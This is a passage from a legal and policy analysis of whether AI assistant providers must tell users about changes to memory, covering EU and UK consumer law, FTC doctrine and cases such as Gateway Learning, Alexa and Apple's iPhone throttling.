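2,050 ÷ 1,058 ≈ 1.9 updates per conversation

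If ChatGPT announced every update, a message would appear about once every eleven turns, or twice per conversation. However, the sample contains only conversations with at least one update, so the rate across all conversations must be lower.

The recruitment rules help to set an upper limit on how often memory updates occurred. Each of the 80 participants had at least 100 conversations, so if the donated data was complete, at most about 13% of the 8,000 or more conversations had an update. The 65 people with any updates averaged about 32 each. Since participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 90 days, that is at most about two and a half a week. Current users might see more, because some of the older conversations may date from before ChatGPT had memory.

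Leaving out memories that users asked for would barely reduce the number of notices. ChatGPT started 96% of these updates itself, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a share of 95% among 7,051 updates in another dataset.

A provider could instead send a weekly digest, or a message only when the memory mechanism changes. OpenAI made three large changes to ChatGPT's memory mechanism between April 2025 and June 2026, so notifying users only of such changes would mean two or three messages a year.

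| When the provider sends a message | Messages per year for an average participant with updates | When the vegetarian would learn that her diet was gone |
|---|---|---|
| At every update | Up to about 130 | Immediately |
| Once a week | Up to 52 | After three or four days on average |
| When the mechanism changes | Two or three | Never, unless she checked her memory |

The digest looks like a reasonable compromise. It would usually contain only a few lines, which the vegetarian could read all at once. But it might arrive on Monday, after she had cooked Saturday's dinner, and a regular email is easy to ignore. It would also miss some changes if the provider built it from the memory that users can see. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants store more, on average, than users can see.

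These figures also describe memories that ChatGPT stored under its older system. OpenAI has not published how often its newer background process removes something, which is the kind of change the vegetarian needs to hear about. If removals are rare, users might tolerate a message about each one, but even the digest could become unreadable if the process rewrites half the summary every night.

### What a notice can do if few people read it

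The discussion so far has assumed that a notice is meant to change what the user does. For that to happen, users have to read it, and sometimes reading isn't enough, since most Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting despite several notices. But a notice can also let outsiders check on the provider, and having to write one can make the provider think before it acts.

Outsiders can check memory changes even if very few users read the notices. ChatGPT has roughly 900 million weekly users. If only one in a thousand opened a notice, the lower rate for software licences, that would be 900,000 people. Some of them would be journalists, researchers or regulators, and a single reader who spots a problem can tell others. If Anthropic had published one line about pruning on 26 March 2026, a programmer whose assistant kept forgetting things could have linked the problem to the pruning that week,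 but users waited 28 days for an explanation.

The notice would have to be public, dated and specific. Xu and colleagues recommend that providers make material changes to their memory rules visible and number each version, so that auditors can tell when the rules changed. Readers will sometimes blame an announced change for an unrelated fault, as people in the photograph experiment did even without an announcement, but a date at least helps researchers test whether the change was responsible.

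The effect on the provider is harder to measure. Laws on data breaches offer a rough comparison, because they require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. American states adopted these laws at different times, which allowed Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti to estimate in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The estimate doesn't show whether this happened because companies improved their security to avoid sending an embarrassing letter or because customers read the letters and protected themselves.

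To announce the pruning, someone at Anthropic would have had to say plainly what Claude would lose, and a colleague might then have asked whether users would accept that. The announcement wouldn't have revealed the bug. A provider that wants to avoid such questions can write "improved session performance", so this benefit probably depends on outsiders reading the notices and complaining about vague ones.

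Neither benefit applies well to edits of an assistant's memory of one person. Only the vegetarian would see the message about her diet, so journalists couldn't learn from it. Nobody at OpenAI decides to delete the memory of her diet, so a duty to notify her wouldn't lead anyone there to reconsider. OpenAI could publish totals, such as how many memories a new system dropped, but that would be a public notice about the system.

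| Purpose | Public notice of a change to the mechanism | Private notice of an edit to one user's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what users do | Mostly fails if few people read it | Fails if that user doesn't read it |
| Letting outsiders check the provider | Still works if a few experts read it | Doesn't work |
| Making the provider think first | Probably still works if outsiders are watching | Doesn't work when the edit is automatic |

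Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is therefore much stronger against private notices than public ones. A provider can justify a public notice even if the vegetarian never opens it, but a message about her own diet is worth sending only if she is likely to read it. The provider should therefore send few such messages and, ideally, show this one when she next asks what to cook.

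## European consumer law on changes to a digital service

European Union law limits providers' freedom to decide which changes to tell users about. A 2019 consumer law sets conditions for changing a digital service that someone uses over time. A newer rule, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans companies from hiding that a software update will make a product worse. Neither rule mentions AI assistants, so applying them to an assistant's memory takes some interpretation.

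### Whom the 2019 law protects

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which lawyers usually call the Digital Content Directive, deals with changes to a service. Member states had to apply the directive through national laws from January 2022. Article 19 covers contracts made after that, so it can apply to any ChatGPT account, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

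An assistant fits the definition of a digital service, which includes any service that lets a consumer create, process, store or access data in digital form. Article 19 protects only users acting outside their trade or profession, so it would not protect most of the programmers whose sessions Claude Code pruned in 2026. Each country can decide whether someone who uses one subscription both at home and at work counts as a consumer.

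The directive also covers people who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. Suppose the vegetarian has a free ChatGPT account. If she leaves on the setting that lets OpenAI improve its models with her chats, the directive probably covers her, because OpenAI is using her data for a further purpose. If she turns the setting off, OpenAI could argue that the directive doesn't cover her because the company now processes her data only to run ChatGPT for her. The wording leaves room for that argument, although it would be odd for a user to lose consumer rights by protecting her privacy, and a provider may well use some of her data for another purpose, such as marketing.

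### The conditions for a change

Article 19 applies when a provider changes a service beyond what is necessary to keep it up to the required standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. Examples of valid reasons in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, include adapting the service to new technology or a larger number of users.

Farinha (2021), in *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, sees this condition as an attempt to stop "blank check" clauses, which let a company change anything for any reason. But Farinha would accept many reasons as valid, including changing an algorithm to get people to engage more with the content. Cutting the cost of running a popular assistant might well qualify too, so the condition is unlikely to prevent many memory changes.

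The change must also come at no extra cost to the consumer. Farinha counts indirect costs, such as needing a better device, and treats moving a free feature into the paid version as a breach. On that reading, a provider could not halve the memory on its free plan and then charge users to restore it.

The provider must then inform the consumer of the change clearly and comprehensibly. For ordinary changes, the article sets no deadline or format. Farinha suggests a message that appears when the consumer first opens the service after the change, and an easy-to-find log of past notices. A changelog alone seems poorly suited to the duty to inform consumers, because it informs only those who look for it.

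In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately cut the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and disclosed this 25 days later. The cut would make a good test case. If a court treated it as a change under Article 19, OpenAI would have to show how and when it had informed its European consumers.

The requirements are stricter if the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way.

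| Effect on the consumer's access or use | What the provider must tell her | When and how | Can she end the contract free of charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, or only minor harm | What has changed | Clearly, with no set time or format | Not under Article 19 |
| More than minor harm | What will change, when, and what she can do about it | Reasonably in advance, on a durable medium | Yes, within 30 days, unless she can keep the old version |

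A durable medium is one that lets a consumer keep a message addressed to her and reread it later in its original form. Email and paper qualify, but a pop-up that disappears when she closes it does not.

The 30 days run from the day she receives the information or the day of the change, whichever is later. If an email arrives on 1 March about a change on 1 April, she has until 1 May. If the provider sends nothing, the period arguably never starts, so her right to end the contract could stay open indefinitely. She can also get back the money she paid in advance for the remaining time. If she ends a €240 annual plan after eight months, that would be €80.

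The provider can avoid all this by letting her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, provided it still meets the required standard. OpenAI's option to return to the old saved-memory list, where users have it, could qualify.

Much therefore depends on what counts as minor. The recitals call for an objective test, based on the purpose of the service and the quality that is normal for services of the same type. Farinha criticises this as vague. The test may also suit memory badly, because the same change can affect two users very differently. If a new system forgets a few old details, the change might count as minor under the test, even for a user whose gluten allergy was one of those details.

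### Whether an edit to one person's memory counts

The directive doesn't define "modification". Farinha reads the term broadly enough to include changes on the provider's servers and changes to a single account. In one example, the company behind the online game World of Warcraft removes an item from a player who obtained it by cheating. In another, Instagram stops showing posts in date order and starts ranking them with an algorithm.

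OpenAI's replacement of ChatGPT's memory system in June 2026 looks like the Instagram example, and Article 19 very probably covers it. The loss of the vegetarian's diet from ChatGPT's memory looks more like the missing game item, since something has disappeared from one person's account. But the game company decided to remove that item, whereas ChatGPT's background process rewrites memories all the time as part of the service she signed up for. A court could reasonably see this as the service working normally. If it instead treated each edit as a change to the service, OpenAI would have to inform people of every one.

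Article 19 therefore probably requires notice of a new memory system but not of the changes that system later makes to one person's entries. Member states have little room to require more, because the directive generally bars them from adding stricter rules on matters it covers.

### Changes that keep the service up to standard

Article 19 does not cover changes needed to keep a service in conformity, meaning up to the standard that the contract and the directive require. An assistant must do what the contract describes. It must also have the features and performance that are normal for such services and that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the provider's public statements, such as an advertisement promising that the assistant will remember its users' preferences.

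The provider must still inform consumers about such updates, including security updates, throughout an ongoing contract. After ChatGPT memories went missing in November 2025, OpenAI may have had to tell its European users about the repair. But the directive doesn't expressly require a provider to announce the fault that made the update necessary.

A user whose assistant loses memories through a fault can demand that the provider fix the service within a reasonable time and free of charge. If the provider can't or won't, she may be entitled to a price reduction or, unless the problem is minor, to end the contract. A user who provides only personal data instead of paying can end the contract even over a minor problem, because there is no price to reduce.

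The directive also makes the vegetarian's case somewhat easier to prove. She has to show that the service falls short, but not that it did so during the contract, because the provider is more likely to know what went wrong. But when a memory is lost, showing that anything is wrong may be the hardest part. She would need evidence that ChatGPT once remembered her diet, such as an old screenshot, and would have to show that its failure to use the fact was more than an occasional mistake.

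### Amazon's email about advertising

German courts have heard a case against Amazon over a change it had announced to its customers. On 3 January 2024, Amazon emailed its German Prime subscribers that films and series on Prime Video would carry some advertising from 5 February. The subscription price would stay the same, and customers did not need to do anything. They could avoid the advertising by paying another €2.99 a month. Subscribers who didn't pay also lost the best picture and sound quality and a feature for watching together from different places.

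The federation of German consumer organisations sued over the email. In *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025), a regional court in Munich (LG München I) held that the email was misleading because subscribers would think the change was coming whether they agreed or not, when in the court's view Amazon needed their consent. The court prohibited Amazon from making such announcements. It also ordered Amazon, once the judgment became final, to send subscribers a correction saying that their contracts included films and series without advertising breaks, except for live programmes.

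Schmitz-Berndt (2026), in *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent*, summarises the ruling as one against the changes themselves. The order was narrower, since it concerned the email and did not require Amazon to remove the advertisements.

Seven months later, a higher Bavarian court ruled against subscribers in BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026). It dismissed the whole of a consumer centre's collective claim for damages, which 180,306 people had joined by January 2026. The centre had sought a refund of the surcharge for those who had paid it, and at least half the subscription price for everyone else. The surcharge claim failed because the judges would have needed individual evidence of whether the email had led each person to pay. The court also held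 that it was not misleading under German unfair-competition law for Amazon to imply that its contract allowed the change, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ruling.

Neither ruling seems to test Article 19 directly. Germany implemented that article in section 327r of its Civil Code, which isn't among the provisions listed at the head of either judgment. But the rulings suggest that even a provider that gives clear, early notice by email can face a dispute over whether it had the right to make the change.

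A dispute over the price of Amazon Prime supports the same conclusion. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, another consumer centre, challenged a letter announcing a price rise. Amazon attributed the rise to general cost changes caused by inflation and did not ask subscribers to agree. According to ARAG's *Einseitige Preiserhöhung bei Amazon Prime unwirksam* (2025), the increase was invalid.

Amazon's email also alerted consumer organisations to the change. Few subscribers would have sued by themselves, but an organisation could challenge the email in court on behalf of many. If a provider silently shortened an assistant's memory, an organisation would have to discover the change before it could sue.

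### Apple, Samsung and the updates that slowed phones

In October 2018, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, announced fines of €5 million for Samsung and €10 million for Apple over harmful updates. The EU did not yet have a specific rule about such updates, and the AGCM acted under more general law.

Samsung repeatedly urged owners of its Galaxy Note 4 to install a version of Android designed for a newer phone. It didn't warn them that the update could cause serious malfunctions, which were expensive to repair once the warranty had expired. Apple pressed owners of various iPhone 6 models to install iOS 10, which it developed for the iPhone 7, without telling them that it needed more power and could cause sudden shutdowns. It then issued another update to reduce the shutdowns, without warning owners that it could slow their phones. Half of Apple's fine was for a separate failure to give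 customers proper information about batteries.

The AGCM relied on Italy's general bans on misleading and aggressive practices. Under the EU law behind those bans, an authority normally must show that a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise make. With a phone, that decision might be to install the update or to buy a new model. An assistant's memory changes on the provider's servers, so the user installs nothing. An authority could still argue that she would have cancelled her subscription or switched to another assistant had she been told, but the link between the practice and her decision is less direct.

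### The ban on withholding bad news about an update

The newer rule does not require proof of any effect on consumers' decisions. It comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which mostly concerns misleading environmental claims and products that wear out too soon. The directive adds several entries to the EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair. One of them, point 23d, bans withholding the fact that a software update "will negatively impact" the use of a digital service.

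The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) confirms that authorities need not show that a practice on this list affects the average consumer's decisions. Point 23d also has no exception for minor harm. But it only bans withholding information, so a provider that announces a worse memory system complies with it.

Whether a change to memory is a software update depends on the directive's definition, which covers updates necessary for conformity, including security updates, and also "a functionality update", a term the directive doesn't define. The same directive defines software updates more narrowly for another consumer law, as only free updates needed for conformity. This suggests that lawmakers deliberately chose the broader wording for the ban.

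A new memory system for ChatGPT probably counts as a software update. The definition does not require the consumer to install anything. Digital services usually run on a company's servers, so a definition that excluded changes made there would miss most of their updates.

Other memory changes are less clearly updates. If a provider makes memories expire sooner, it could argue that it has only changed a setting and hasn't updated any software. It could also argue that a functionality update has to improve something, since one recital describes such updates as enhancing features. That reading would give companies the most freedom to stay silent about changes that only make the service worse, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. But the recital on point 23d uses the example of a company inviting phone owners to update their operating system, so a provider could fairly reply that lawmakers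 had a different situation in mind. When ChatGPT's background process drops the vegetarian's diet, that is probably not an update, because it changes her data and not the software.

### Faults the provider has not found

Point 23d concerns withholding a fact about what an update will do. A provider that unknowingly ships a bug has no such fact to withhold, so it doesn't seem to break the rule.

While the EU was negotiating the directive, DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry group, asked lawmakers in its *Empowering Consumers Trilogue paper* (2023) to limit the proposed ban on early obsolescence to intentional practices. Point 23d doesn't mention intention. According to its recital, companies that develop an update can generally be expected to know about its harmful effects, while other sellers can depend on reliable information from developers or authorities. A provider that avoided testing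 for a likely problem might therefore struggle to defend itself by claiming it didn't know.

Claude Code's length limit of April 2026 shows how this could work, although the rule did not yet apply and most of the users were probably professionals. Anthropic's early tests had found no harm, so it had none to disclose when it introduced the limit. A later evaluation did find harm, and Anthropic withdrew the limit. The case for a breach would have been much stronger if Anthropic had kept the limit without telling users about the harm.

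### Guidance and enforcement so far

There is little official guidance on point 23d. None of the 21 questions in the European Commission's document is about software updates. The Commission plans to revise its formal guidance once it has court rulings and enforcement decisions to draw on.

Point 23d also depends on national law. The European Commission's *Sustainable consumption* page gives 27 March 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt the necessary measures. In December 2025, Heuking's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the EmpCo Directive* (2025) reported that Germany's bill was still before parliament, and Arendt & Medernach's *Bill Of Law 8648 Implementing Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2025) described a bill in Luxembourg. The Commission wrote in June 2026 that the process was still under way. If a country is late, a consumer there generally can't rely on the directive itself against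 a private company.

By early December 2026 the ban had applied for only ten weeks, and there seems to be no published decision about an AI assistant. *Software obsolescence as a business model* (2025), by the consumer group Euroconsumers, warns that rules of this kind need determined enforcement because deception is often hard to prove. Changes to an assistant's memory may be especially hard to pursue because the evidence of what a provider knew about its memory system is usually inside the company, whereas an investigator can test a phone before and after an update.

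### The rules applied to three invented changes

Suppose a provider makes three changes to an assistant in the EU. The users are consumers under the Digital Content Directive, and their countries have put point 23d into law.

| Invented change | What Article 19 would require | Whether point 23d would ban silence |
|---|---|---|
| Memories expire after six months instead of lasting until the user deletes them | Notice, probably by email in advance with a right to leave | Probably |
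| A new summary recalls more overall but loses one in ten entries over a year old, as the provider's tests show | Notice; advance warning and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor | Probably, as regards the known losses |
| A routine update contains an undiscovered bug that erases some memories | No workable advance notice of the loss; the user can demand a repair | Not before the provider finds the bug; uncertain afterwards |

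The shorter retention period is the easiest case, because the provider knows what it will delete and when. If it has advertised that the assistant gets to know people over time, it will have trouble calling the loss minor. Users like the vegetarian, who mentioned her diet months ago, would benefit from an email.

With the new summary, the provider would probably want to announce the better recall and leave out the losses. Point 23d seems well suited to preventing this. Its recital refers to harm to any of a phone's features, so an improvement elsewhere doesn't appear to offset it. Under Article 19, the provider could argue that losing one old entry in ten is minor, particularly if rival assistants forget more.

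Farinha is concerned about updates that combine good and bad changes, because consumers have to accept both or give up the service. A user who gives up an assistant can also lose the other nine entries in its memory. Letting people stay on the old memory system would solve that, though the provider would have to maintain two systems.

The outcome is harder to predict if the provider never measured the memory losses. A regulator could argue that the provider should have known about them, but that is a weaker basis for applying a ban on withholding facts than showing that it did know.

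Whether point 23d covers the bug may depend on when the provider finds it. Suppose the provider ships the update to a tenth of its users on Monday and finds the bug on Thursday. If it continues the rollout without a warning, it knows that the update will harm the next group, so point 23d should apply. The word "will" fits the first group badly, because the harm to them has already happened. A regulator could still use the general ban on misleading omissions, but would have to show a likely effect on users' decisions.

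If the provider can't restore the erased entries, the first group may be entitled to a price reduction or to end their contracts. But they can use these rights only if they find out about the loss. Data-protection law has separate rules on lost personal data.

### The AI Act and the planned Digital Fairness Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency rules, but they don't cover changes to a service. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Companies and public bodies that use AI must disclose deepfakes, certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

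People must get this information by their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the chatbot rule on the vegetarian's first day with ChatGPT and replace the whole memory system a year later without having to notify her again under Article 50.

The European Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act does not yet give users any rights. It could include a rule on memory changes, since memory is a form of personalisation.

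### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom had left the EU before member states had to apply Article 19, and it has no equivalent general rule. If a company has the right to modify digital content, section 40 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the modified version to still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The section doesn't require the company to tell consumers about the modification or let them end the contract because of it.

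These rules mainly protect people who have paid, so a user of a free assistant may get little from them. It is also debatable whether an assistant that runs on a company's servers is digital content or a service, which the Act treats differently. Under the Act's rules on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it lets a company change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. A British subscriber could object to such a term, but section 40 would not entitle her to an email saying that the company had used it.

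## United States law on unannounced changes

No general US federal rule requires companies to tell customers when they change a product. Disputes about unannounced changes usually fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

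### When silence is deceptive

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which products she buys or how she uses them. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of information about health, safety or a product's central features.

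The FTC's *International Harvester Co* (1984), a decision about tractors, gives the clearest account of how this test applies to silence. It describes two ways that leaving something out can deceive. A seller can tell half the truth, as when advertisements claimed that Geritol, a vitamin and iron supplement, could reduce tiredness but didn't mention that most tiredness has other causes. A seller can also imply something false by staying silent. Buyers assume that any new car can reach 55 miles an hour, so a dealer who doesn't mention that a car's top speed is 35 deceives them.

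The FTC does not treat a "pure omission" as deceptive, even if some customers have the wrong idea. A pure omission occurs when the seller has said nothing on a subject and the silence has no particular meaning. The FTC reasoned that people can be mistaken about almost anything, including the salt in canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and no advertisement could correct every mistake.

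Suppose a provider advertises an assistant that remembers its users' preferences, then makes memories expire after a month without telling them. If the provider keeps running the advertisement, the FTC would have a good case that it misleads people by omitting the expiry. If the provider withdraws the advertisement, the FTC would have to argue that the old claim still misleads people who signed up because of it. That argument could work, because deception law also protects decisions about how to use a product after buying it.

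The vegetarian has a weaker case. OpenAI warns on its help page that what ChatGPT remembers from past chats may change, and it doesn't promise to keep any particular detail. She might reasonably expect ChatGPT to remember something as basic as her diet, but OpenAI's silence about one lost entry looks much more like a pure omission.

### When silence is unfair

A pure omission can still be unfair. The FTC explained its unfairness test in 1980, and Congress later put the main part into the statute. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Trivial and speculative harms don't count, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either. But a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a risk to health.

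International Harvester's tractors met this test. If a farmer loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, petrol could shoot out and catch fire. The company made about 1.3 million petrol tractors after 1939, and the FTC knew of twelve accidents that had injured people, one of them fatally:

12 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 0.0009%

The FTC found that selling the tractors without a warning was not deceptive, because the risk was so low that the company's silence did not falsely imply they were fit for normal use. But the silence was unfair, because the injuries were terrible and a warning would have been fairly cheap. When the company finally ran an effective campaign in 1980, it wrote to 630,000 customers and bought advertising for a total of about $2.8 million, or roughly $4.40 per customer.

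The company argued that farmers could have avoided the accidents by leaving the cap alone, as its manuals advised. The FTC replied that farmers knew opening a hot tank was bad practice but didn't know fuel could erupt from it. People can't reasonably be expected to avoid a danger if they don't understand why the precaution matters.

That reasoning applies well to some memory losses. Suppose a fault erases users' food allergies from an assistant's memory, and the provider finds out but says nothing. A user with a gluten allergy could protect herself by mentioning it in every request, but she has no reason to if the assistant has suggested safe recipes for months. Emailing the affected users would cost far less than the tractor campaign. If someone became ill, the provider's silence would probably be unfair.

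A substantial injury to the vegetarian would be harder to show. If she notices that a recipe contains chicken, she loses a minute. Unknowingly eating chicken stock might upset her badly, but the FTC would probably see that as emotional harm. The FTC could add up small harms across millions of users, but it would then have to weigh them against the cost of sending all those messages and the attention they take up.

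The tractor decision also limits the disclosures the FTC should normally require to matters that almost every consumer would consider essential, such as whether a product is fit for its purpose or has a serious hidden danger. Unfairness law therefore seems to support a warning about a serious loss that the provider knows about, but not a message each time a background process rewrites a memory.

### Changing the rules after collecting the data

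An AI assistant's memory can also expand without the user's knowledge. When ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats in April 2025, conversations from when its memory was more limited could affect later replies. Since 2004, the FTC has objected to companies changing how they use data they have already collected. It brought a case that year against Gateway Learning, the company behind the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products.

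Gateway's privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised to tell customers about material changes, on its website or by email, and let them opt out. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting out customers' details in April 2003, including their names, addresses, phone numbers and purchases, and their children's age range and gender.

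On 20 June 2003 Gateway posted a new policy that allowed the sharing. It did not contact existing customers or mark what had changed, and it kept renting out information it had collected under the old promise. It had earned only $4,608 when it stopped on about 1 July.

The FTC brought three charges:

- Gateway deceived customers by breaking its promise not to share their information.
- It acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it already had.
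- It deceived customers again by failing to tell them about the change, as it had promised.

The unfairness charge matters most for a provider that never promised to announce changes, because the charge doesn't depend on such a promise. Notice alone would not have been enough either. The settlement, which the FTC accepted by five votes to none, required Gateway to get customers' express consent before sharing the old data, and to give up the $4,608. It also barred the company from applying future material changes to old data without consent. Howard Beales, director of the FTC's consumer bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." But Gateway admitted no violation, and because it settled, no court tested the FTC's theory.

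The FTC applied the same idea to AI in February 2024, when its technology blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned against quietly changing terms of service. The post said a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using customers' data for something new, such as training AI, and told them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) took this to mean that companies need customers' affirmative consent to make retroactive material changes to a privacy policy.

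Expanding an assistant's memory doesn't automatically break this rule. Gateway gave personal information to third parties, while an assistant that reads a user's old chats to personalise her replies may share nothing with anyone else. Much depends on what the provider said when it collected the chats. If it said it would use them to provide and improve the service, memory may fall within that purpose. If it promised to keep chats from before a certain date out of memory and later included them without asking, the case would look much more like Gateway's.

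The same line of cases is of little help to someone whose assistant forgets things, because an assistant that forgets the vegetarian's diet isn't putting her information to a new use.

### Whether the present Commission agrees

The FTC's position on AI has changed since 2024. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* cites a Wired report that the agency had removed at least three posts about AI published under its previous chair. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* names two deleted posts, but not the February 2024 warning. Deleting that warning would not change Section 5, and the FTC reached the Gateway settlement under George W. Bush, a Republican.

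The FTC's recent cases are a better guide. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) says the agency has become more lenient towards AI products but still pursues false claims about them. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the FTC was to review existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, concluding that the tool was not unlawful merely because someone might use it for fraud.

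The FTC finalized an order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed that it developed the tool using a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but the FTC said the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic writing.

The enforcement cases that DiResta describes all concern companies' statements about their products or services, and none concerns an unannounced change. The present FTC therefore seems more likely to act if a provider breaks a public promise about memory than if it changes memory without having made one. The agency could still bring charges like two of the three against Gateway. It is less clear whether it would bring the third, for unfairness, against an AI company today.

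A July 2026 proposal could bring some hidden instructions under Section 5. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers by steering an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. The company may be able to avoid deceiving them by truthfully explaining the system's aims. DiResta notes that the explanation would have to be clear and conspicuous, so burying it in the terms of service would not be enough.

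The proposal grew out of a dispute over state regulation. Inside Privacy (2026) traces it to an executive order that required the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs because of state law. The digital-rights group EFF opposes the proposal, and in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

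Suppose a provider adds an instruction to its assistant's system prompt to recommend a partner's meal kits, and the vegetarian's next dinner plan is full of them. Under the proposal, the FTC could call the undisclosed aim deceptive, but it could do the same if the instruction had been there since she opened her account. The proposal covers hidden aims, so it would not require notice of an ordinary change to the system prompt, such as Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies. It also wouldn't cover most faults, because the FTC accepts that wrong answers alone don't necessarily break the law.

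### What Amazon kept after deletion requests

In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of mishandling what its voice assistant, Alexa, had stored. By default, Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely. It told parents they could delete the recordings, but when they did, it kept written transcripts of some of them. The government also alleged that Amazon had failed to delete all the location data users asked it to remove.

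Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and some old recordings and location data. Amazon also had to tell users about the case and explain its rules for keeping and deleting data. It could no longer use voice or location data to improve its products after a user had asked Amazon to delete that data.

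Amazon was accused of deceiving users about what happened after they asked it to delete data, not of failing to announce a change. A provider would run a similar risk if its assistant told a user it had forgotten her address while the company kept a copy for later use. Amazon's penalty is a less useful guide because it was for breaking federal rules on children's privacy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, so a provider might face only an order to change its practices.

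### Slower iPhones and a missing PlayStation feature

Private lawsuits and state governments can make it much more expensive for a company not to tell users about a change. Italy fined Apple for not warning owners that an update could slow their iPhones, but the company paid far more in the United States over the same conduct. In December 2017, the developer of a speed-testing app published results suggesting that Apple's software was slowing the phones, and Apple confirmed it. Some owners had already suspected that Apple wanted them to buy new phones.

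Apple agreed in 2020 to settle a nationwide class action for between $310 million and $500 million. Later that year, it agreed to pay another $113 million to settle an investigation by more than thirty states. It denied wrongdoing. The agreement with the states also required Apple to give customers truthful information about battery health, performance and power management on its website, in the installation notes for updates and on the phone itself.

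These terms resemble a duty of notice, but they bind only Apple and cover only these subjects. The case was easier to prove than most memory cases would be, because anyone could run the same speed test on two phones and compare the scores.

Sony was sued over a change to its PlayStation 3 that it had announced in advance. The console's "Other OS" feature let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. In March 2010 Sony announced that an update on 1 April would remove the feature for security reasons. Owners who refused the update would lose access to Sony's online network and some newer games.

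Some of them sued, arguing that Sony had sold the console with both features and was now making them choose between the two. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2011, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2014, and Sony later settled for $3.75 million. Sony's announcement gave owners a few days to prepare but didn't settle whether the company could remove something they had paid for. An AI assistant's users would have even less choice, since they usually can't refuse a change.

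### The suit over Gemini's access to messages

A lawsuit against Google shows how hard it can be for users to challenge an unannounced change in federal court. The plaintiffs claimed that Google used to require users to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but later switched it on by default. As the National Law Review describes the complaint, Thomas Thele, a plaintiff, said he had not turned the setting on, received no notice of the change and never agreed to let Google analyse his messages. He wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose messages Gemini had tracked in this way.

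Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit on 7 July 2026. She found that the two plaintiffs had failed to show that Gemini had harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. According to Inside Class Actions, the plaintiffs described what Gemini could do but gave no facts to show that it had accessed or used their data. Thele listed the kinds of information Gemini might learn, such as medical and financial details, but did not identify particular messages.

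MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, so the case could continue after the dismissal. She did not rule that Google was entitled to make the change without telling anyone.

But a silent change tends to hide exactly the facts they lacked. A user who doesn't know that an assistant has started reading her email is unlikely to have saved proof of which messages it read. A label showing the sources behind a reply might help, if she noticed it and took a screenshot. The FTC doesn't face the same obstacle in a deception case, since it has to show only that a practice was likely to mislead people in a way that mattered to them, not that it injured anyone.

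### What state laws add

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress on chatbots, but most of the notices they require are not about memory changes. Several laws in California and New York address closely related subjects.

| Law | What the company must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
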